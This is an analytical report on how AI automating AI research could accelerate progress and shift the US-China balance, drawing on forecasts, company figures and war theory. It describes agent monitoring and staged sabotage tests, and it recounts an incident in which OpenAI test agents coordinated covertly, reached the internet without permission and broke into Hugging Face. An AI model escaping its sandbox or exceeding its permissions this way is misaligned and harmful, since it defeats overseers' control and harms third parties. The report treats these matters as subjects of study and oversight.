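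In November METR published the first detailed outside assessment. Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

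METR's conclusion is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. If the pace has doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone made progress a little more than 1.5 times as fast. More chips, more staff or better data could account for the rest. The pace could also double once and stay there, without self-sustaining acceleration, if the loop remains below the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

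Outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that anyone relying on the best evidence so far about the feedback loop has to trust METR's judgement.

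### Lines in the companies' own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

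Such a threshold is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. The company has to estimate this from surveys, past trends and staff opinions, each of which could be biased toward the answer it would prefer. In its review of the February risk report, METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. This could happen if AI automated most of the work.

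A danger threshold can lead a company to restrict how it uses a model. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's model Astra might have critical hacking abilities under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced no comparable restriction for reaching the research-intern goal, although it described stricter safety standards it had adopted after the Hugging Face incident.

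Both companies now report many figures about automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26 to 60 per cent, Anthropic would not have to do anything because of that change alone.

### What outsiders would need to know

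*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that outside evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators that would give a fuller picture of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether oversight is keeping up. By oversight they mean that people understand the research and exercise informed control over it.

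| Indicator | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rise may mean that AI is replacing human labour |
| Division of computing among research activities | A shift towards running AI systems internally suggests more automated labour |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing the work to checking it |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast algorithms and data are improving |
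| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as which models to train | How much control people have handed over |
| Defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people checked it | Whether human review catches errors |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Whether the company would notice a real attempt |
| List of actions AI systems may take without approval | Where automation has removed a human check |

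Only one of the indicators, the fall in required computing, measures the pace of progress directly. Most of the others are ambiguous on their own. For example, computing could take a larger share of a company's spending because the company bought chips for bigger training runs, with no change in who does the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

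Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To find out which, a company can stage sabotage attempts by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting, then count how many its monitors detect. But a system told to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted.

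The indicators could also show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A company could easily ask both kinds of team the same questions about uplift. Anthropic has published a related figure, which is that safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing for AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

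Companies won't want to publish everything on the list. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies share the more sensitive figures with outside auditors, or report them confidentially to governments, which could release totals for the whole industry. Researchers can already use public sources to estimate a company's staff numbers and how it divides its computing. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the figure that would bear most directly on the feedback loop, the share of technical advances that AI produces. To calculate it, a company would have to decide who gets the credit when a person chose the question and an agent did everything else.

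## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Company figures only cover the past, so any claim about 2028 rests on a forecast. Forecasters have tried to answer three questions: when AI systems will be able to do AI research, whether progress will then speed up, and by how much. The answer to the first doesn't determine the other two. A forecaster might expect full automation in 2028 but little acceleration, because experiments need chips, or a large acceleration while people still do part of the work.

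### When AI will do the research

In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated that there was about a 30 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported that month. The forecast covers only full automation, and could be correct even if successors arrived no faster than before.

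The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a slightly earlier milestone, which it calls the automated coder. An AI system qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median (the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. A third member, Brendan Halstead, put the chance at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

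A much larger panel gave much later dates, but for a harder test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the two expert figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

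To qualify, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that fully automated AI research but was mediocre at legal work would not qualify. The 2050 figure therefore doesn't show when AI research will be automated, and it doesn't rebut Clark's forecast.

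The definition doesn't explain the whole gap. AI Futures also forecasts when AI will match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, and Halstead thinks this would probably happen within five years of an automated coder. The panel's question is also odd in that it asks people to predict what panellists will believe. After critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier question of this type, it corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

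### The extrapolation to mid-2028

Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which Chan and colleagues say has doubled about every three months since 2024.

The date depends heavily on the doubling time and on how reliable the AI has to be. Suppose that a three-month project takes 500 hours of work. In May 2026 METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 3.1 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. At a 50 per cent success rate, 16 hours is a convenient starting point because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Extending both figures gives these dates for a 500-hour horizon:

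| Doubling time | At 50 per cent success | At 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the pace Chan and colleagues use) | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 131 days (METR's estimate for the period since 2023) | Early 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 7 months (the pace before 2024) | Spring 2029 | Summer 2030 |

Mid-2028 is therefore a fairly cautious date if the recent pace holds, and an optimistic one if the older pace returns.

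The fast trend is only about two years old, and companies were buying chips very quickly throughout that time. The extrapolation also extends far beyond the longest tasks used to test it. Most importantly, months-long research projects are usually much messier than METR's tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days to work, but they had trouble with judgement after a few hours. Progress could also be faster than the extrapolation implies, because AI that speeds up research would shorten the doubling time.

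Even if time horizons are extrapolated correctly, forecasting when an automated coder will arrive requires an assumption about the time horizon it would need. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo used to require three years at 80 per cent success, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

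### From an automated coder to faster research

Because of these problems, AI Futures added two other methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates the productivity gains that software engineers get from AI.

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast and that an automated coder would make it about 20 times as fast. He subtracts 1 from each multiple, because a multiple of 1 means no speedup, and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If AI now made coding only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation would give spring 2029.

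The five-month figure rests partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. The 1.25 is the median for staff chosen because they used Claude Code heavily, and the 4 is an average from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different people. All three methods give similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he chose his inputs.

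*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages, according to its chapter list: AI automates coding, then it automates research taste, and then an intelligence explosion follows. Research taste is AI Futures' term for skill at deciding which experiments to run, which is still needed when AI can code them quickly. As AI systems become more capable, they do more of the coding and choose better experiments, so their developer finds improvements faster. Those improvements go into the next system, which is better at both tasks.

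Research taste matters a great deal in these forecasts. The forecasters estimate that the best human researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's, and they allow for AI's taste to keep improving. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project names the rate of improvement as the main reason Kokotajlo expects a faster take-off than Lifland. There is little evidence about this rate. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste problems with checkable answers. In the shadow evaluations, an earlier model showed poor judgement in open-ended work.

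In August the group changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a new AI system has been trained on them. This made the predicted take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation time would suggest. The model still leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could speed up the take-off. Halstead also worries about sequential steps that no model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum take-off time of six months.

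### Whether progress will speed up

METR's survey *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be a threefold acceleration. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much, its effective compute rises fourfold.

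The median forecast was 20 per cent among eight experts and 8 per cent among ten superforecasters. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so an explosion that began in the middle of 2028 would probably come too late to count.

METR then asked the participants to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5 per cent. METR infers that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. Both groups still thought the acceleration unlikely, however. The experts gave it a better than even chance only if a panel agreed that AI could *replace* human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. This fits the arithmetic of partial automation,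 in which most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Asking both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. People who agree about the feedback loop can therefore still disagree widely about whether it would give a rival state much to fear.

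METR calls these results only suggestive. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute studied acceleration indirectly, by asking its panel about things that a feedback loop might change. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40 per cent by 2030, and the capacity of large data centres to grow in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. These forecasts describe a fast-growing industry, but nothing in them suggests an intelligence explosion.

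Estimates of the size of the acceleration are even more speculative. Besides Davidson and Houlden's simulations, there is a rough range in Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. The essay suggests that automated researchers might raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a fifth, double it or, in a case it calls unlikely, multiply it by ten. At worst, they would find the same gains people would have found, only sooner. The essay adds that most outsiders already can't keep up with AI progress and might not notice if it became much faster.

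### Where researchers divide

Interviews can show why experts disagree, which the median survey answer can't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

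Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both.

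The division may have as much to do with where people work as with the evidence. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. One student said an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

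Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, in which case rival governments might not see an intelligence explosion coming. The abstract gives the number as 17 of 25, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this. The difference may come from how Field and colleagues counted qualified answers. A professor from China said that people there doubt an intelligence explosion is possible. If Chinese officials share that view, they have less reason to fear an American lead, but one professor's impression is very weak evidence.

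Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. People who find the subject silly were probably less likely to spend an hour on it, so the finding that 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks can't be applied to the field as a whole.

### How earlier forecasts did

Some forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists several of the forecast's errors. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI during 2027.

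| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months behind on one index |
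| Forecasting Research Institute experts, late 2025 | AI scores 14 per cent on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 | 33 per cent soon after the survey closed |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The longest 80 per cent time horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The Institute's experts have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, and an earlier study by the Institute found the same on three other tests. The coding result is less dramatic than the percentages suggest, because the test had 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the Institute's post, so 33 per cent means five correct answers. Experts who underestimate benchmark scores could also still be right about general AI in 2050, if high scores turn out to matter less in practice than people hope.

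The makers of *AI 2027* calculate that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with AI's contribution to research further behind than most other measures. Their forecasts for an automated coder have moved both later and earlier. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of Lifland's models gave a median of 2027 for a similar milestone, and a revised version a month later gave 2029, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2052. A new model in December moved the group's median three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, rather than to new evidence. New evidence then moved the medians about a year and a half earlier. Because changes to the model alone can shift these forecasts by several years, they don't support much confidence in a particular year.

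### Interests and assumptions

Clark's employer profits if investors believe that AI will soon build its own successors, but he may still be right, and he can see internal results that outsiders can't. AI Futures Project gives such predictions a little weight, reasoning that there would be good reason to doubt an automated coder by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected one. The companies' forecasts can at least be checked. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6 per cent chance.

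Independent forecasters have biases too, since people who spend years modelling an intelligence explosion probably thought it plausible to begin with. The Institute's panel avoids some of that selection, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, which leaves little time to work through the feedback loop. Even careful modelling involves guesswork. Lifland attributes much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo about the automated coder to different intuitions about where coding agents are heading.

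Since August, AI Futures has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some members had assumed this while the group's documents implied the opposite. Development is already slower than that in places, because OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra. The forecasts suit a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs a forecast of what happens if nobody does. But because they don't allow for delays, their dates will be too early for a government trying to guess when a rival will automate its research, even if AI Futures' model is right.

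## How a short lead could become a large capability gap

Suppose a government learns that its rival will automate AI research four months before it can do so itself. Whether that matters depends on how much AI improves in four months. When progress accelerates, the capability gap between the two sides' AI may grow even though the lead is still four months.

### Four months under two growth laws

The following example is this report's own arithmetic, not a forecast. Two rivals start at the same algorithmic efficiency, but one starts four months later. Both follow the growth law in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, in which efficiency (A) grows at a rate proportional to A^1.39 and first doubles after 4.5 months. They have equal numbers of chips, neither copies the other, and efficiency has no ceiling.

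With steady growth, efficiency would double every 4.5 months for both. The leader would always be 2^(4/4.5), or about 1.9, times as efficient as the follower. Under the accelerating law, the ratio grows:

| Months after the leader starts | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio if progress accelerates | Ratio if growth is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 13 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
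| 16 | 114 | 13 | 8.8 | 1.9 |

The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, so the lead never changes.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that assumption, a ratio of 8.8 corresponds to a gap of about 14 points in month 16, up from about 4 points in month 4. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the four-month lead would have grown to about a year's progress at the recent pace. This conversion is very rough, because it extends a pattern from past models to much more capable ones.

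The example also relies on a λ of 1.40, which is implausibly high. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the ratio in month 16 is about 3.5. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that the exponent is 0.8, progress slows and the ratio falls to about 1.6. A short lead therefore becomes a large gap only if the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress, and the estimates of *r* leave that uncertain.

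A ceiling on efficiency would eventually close the gap. If efficiency could rise no further than the leader's level in month 16, the follower would catch up in month 20, giving the leader four months to secure a lasting advantage. But Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and the leader in this example has gained only about two.

Unequal access to chips would make the lead itself grow. Suppose a chip shortage makes the follower progress half as fast as the leader did at the same level of efficiency. The follower then needs 24 months to reach the level the leader reached in 12. Because it started four months late, it gets there in month 28, so the lead has grown from four months to 16 months. In month 16, the leader is about 43 times as efficient as the follower.

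### How far behind China is

Most writers on this subject have China in mind as the rival. Epoch AI data to December 2025 show that every model at the top of the Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a lag of up to nine months.

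These lags are longer than the four months in the example. With an eight-month lead and equal chips, the leader would be about 28 times as efficient as the follower in month 16 under the accelerating law, and 3.4 times as efficient under steady growth.

Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart in Stanford University's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 3 per cent in October, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year.

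A gap of several months can look like near parity when expressed as a percentage. The best models scored about 159 on the Capabilities Index in spring 2026. A gap of 8 points is only 5 per cent of that score, but is about seven months of progress at the recent average pace. The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is harder to dismiss, although it depends on one DeepSeek model that ranked sixth on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

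Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how quickly abilities spread. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, and 8 points lower on the index. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open model at its release.

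Epoch AI's figures also show how the capability gap created by a lag depends on how quickly the leading models improve. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. American models had improved quickly in those months, so a lag of about five months left Moonshot almost 8 points behind.

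These lags mostly compare released models, but companies use new systems internally first. If an American company used its best model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company did so for one month, a measured lag of seven months would mean a true lag of nine. Acceleration would make this error much larger. In month 16 of the example, a rival that could see only what the leader had three months earlier would underestimate the leader's efficiency about sixfold. A rival that knows about the secrecy might instead overestimate the leader by imagining hidden models.

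The leading American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. Several American companies might therefore go through an intelligence explosion within months of one another. That would limit any one company's power but would not reassure the Chinese government.

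### Chips and export controls

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's binding constraint in AI is its supply of advanced chips and memory, where it is far behind the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as an advantage in AI, but electricity is useful for AI only if there are chips to run on it.

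Estimates of the computing used to train individual models give a rough idea of the difference between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI's GPT-5 about four times as much. It labels its estimates for all three models speculative. They also don't show how many chips each country has, because a company can use a small or a large share of its chips for one training run.

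The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks China's progress raises doubts about whether the restrictions work. He attributes that progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to Chinese hardware. Qian reports that a shortage of computing power makes researchers in China less free to try new ideas. Both could be right, because Chinese laboratories might keep pace on benchmarks by learning from American work and using their chips carefully, but still be unable to run enough experiments to take the lead.

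Export controls would probably matter more once AI does the research. Today, a laboratory short of chips can hire more people, although few Chinese laboratories have done so on an American scale. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Under full automation, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips would have only about a tenth as many automated researchers, if both were equally efficient. Few of the Chinese models now near the top of a benchmark could make up for that shortage.

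### What a follower can copy

Developers who are behind can catch up most easily by using published research, as they did when the Muon optimizer spread from the NanoGPT speedrun. Ideas flow both to and from China, which produces 41 per cent of the most important AI papers, according to Caixin Global. But a company that expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to stop publishing, and its best algorithms may already be secret.

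Distillation can pass on abilities without revealing how the developer achieved them, but it requires access to the better model's output. American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and Ahmed lists the resulting crackdown among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If a company kept its best research model for internal use, rivals could distil only from the weaker models it sold.

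Researchers also carry ideas when they move between countries. Some prominent ones have returned from the United States to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but most stay. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at leading American ones. However, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the fall in the last year, according to The Next Web (2026). Both trends could continue, with the United States keeping the researchers it has but attracting fewer new ones.

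Automation might make hiring a rival's staff less useful. If AI agents made most of the discoveries, a departing researcher might know only a small part of what the laboratory had learned, and that part would go out of date faster.

Theft could transfer far more at once. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copied them would have the model itself without paying for the research or training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could guard against such theft by requiring companies to run some automated researchers on networks disconnected from the outside world.

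A follower that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it, and an accelerating leader would soon have a better one, so a single theft would give the follower only temporary parity. Frequent theft would limit the gap but not close it. If everything the leader develops leaks after two months, the lead can never exceed two months, but in month 16 the leader is still about 3.7 times as efficient as the follower.

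### Cyber operations and intelligence

A lead in AI would probably affect cyber operations first, because most of that work happens on computers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, warned the Senate that year that AI surpassing human abilities might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon".

Cyber weapons have been less decisive so far. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in the war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when the army needs it.

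In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why states have used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. Attackers can't confidently predict what an operation will do, complex secrecy rules hinder them, and they struggle to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to expand the strategic potential of cyber operations, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

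An accident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that agents can already supply some of that labour. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. No human expert planned the operation. Disabling a country's air defences at a chosen hour is still much harder, though, and an attacker can't rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery.

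The gap in cyber skills may also be wider than the gap in general ability. British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. It scored 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These figures come from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage, so they deserve some caution. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) note in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* that nobody yet knows exactly what AI-run offensive operations will be able to do, or when.

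Software could quickly speed up intelligence analysis. A state that records more calls and satellite images than its staff can study could set millions of AI analysts to work on the backlog. The AI analysts couldn't photograph a place that no satellite passes over, and new satellites and human sources take years to put in place. Cyber operations can fill some of these gaps by stealing documents. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

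### Weapons that need factories

AI could design a weapon much faster than anyone could build it. Suppose a new submarine takes ten years, four for design and six for construction, sea trials and crew training. If AI cut the design work to a month, the submarine would still take just over six years. A rival state would have much of that time to notice the shipyard's activity and respond.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even very capable AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time and new materials need new supply chains. Robots might eventually run those experiments and build the factories, but that may take some time, since they succeed at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. China leads in robotics, according to the same summary, and a country with more factories might build more weapons, even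 if their design is slightly worse.

Some weapons need little industry. New software can improve existing drones overnight if they have the right sensors and processors. Biological weapons are more frightening. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. An attacker might therefore benefit from faster design sooner than a defender. An attacking state would still have to worry that the virus would reach its own population.

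Armed forces also have to adopt what their engineers produce. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a 2026 chapter on military AI, lists effective governance and regulation among the factors that determine military competitiveness, along with talent, data and computing. An army might have a much better AI system but leave it unused for years because commanders don't trust it or procurement rules delay its use. A rival a few months behind could then catch up before the leader has changed how it fights. Slow adoption is less likely to give rivals that time in cyber operations, where a small unit could use a new system without retraining the rest of the army.

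### Whether nuclear weapons cancel the advantage

A nuclear state with weaker AI than its rival can still deter an attack if it has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide this because they are hard to find.

Some writers fear that superhuman AI could find and destroy these forces, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

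Software could combine signals from existing radars, satellites and underwater microphones, and perhaps find patterns that human analysts miss. But it can't detect a submarine that leaves no trace in the data, and a denser network of underwater sensors would take years to install. Besides better guidance, missile defence needs interceptors, which have to be manufactured and tested.

The attacker also has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its rival has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. An attacker that cared about its own cities would be unlikely to accept those odds, and in practice it could not test the whole attack in advance.

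That calculation would not hold if one flaw exposed every launcher at once. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might do that without any new factories, so command networks look like a more plausible weak point in an intelligence explosion than the submarines themselves. The defender could reduce the risk by adding backup communications and keeping critical equipment off shared networks, but it would have to do so before it knew what flaws the leader's AI could find.

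AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues suggest that gains in areas that favour defence could even make relations between states more stable. If AI found and repaired software flaws faster than attackers could use them, a state with a large lead might be safer without making its rival less safe. But whether a defensive gain is harmless depends on what it defends against. A perfect missile shield, for example, would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

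## Theories of preventive war and of racing

A government that expects a rival to gain a large lead in AI could attack while it still has a fair chance of winning. But war destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so both should prefer a deal that divides the stakes roughly as a war would, without the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states so often fail to reach such deals. A state whose power is rising can promise to be generous later, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

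Fearon gave two other explanations for war. The first is that states hide their real strength and have reasons to bluff, so they may misjudge what a war would bring. The second is that the prize may be impossible to divide. He gave the second less weight because states can usually find some compromise. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that they could draw lots if nothing else worked.

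### A promise that cannot bind

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. Both value the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so holding the prize forever is worth 10. A war settles who keeps it and costs each side 1. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each.

Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent in the next period. Its rival could then get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting, so the rival will never settle for less than 8. That leaves at most 2 for the declining state, whatever the rival promises today. The rival can give up the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. The best peace the declining state can believe in is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Fighting now is worth 4, so the declining state attacks.

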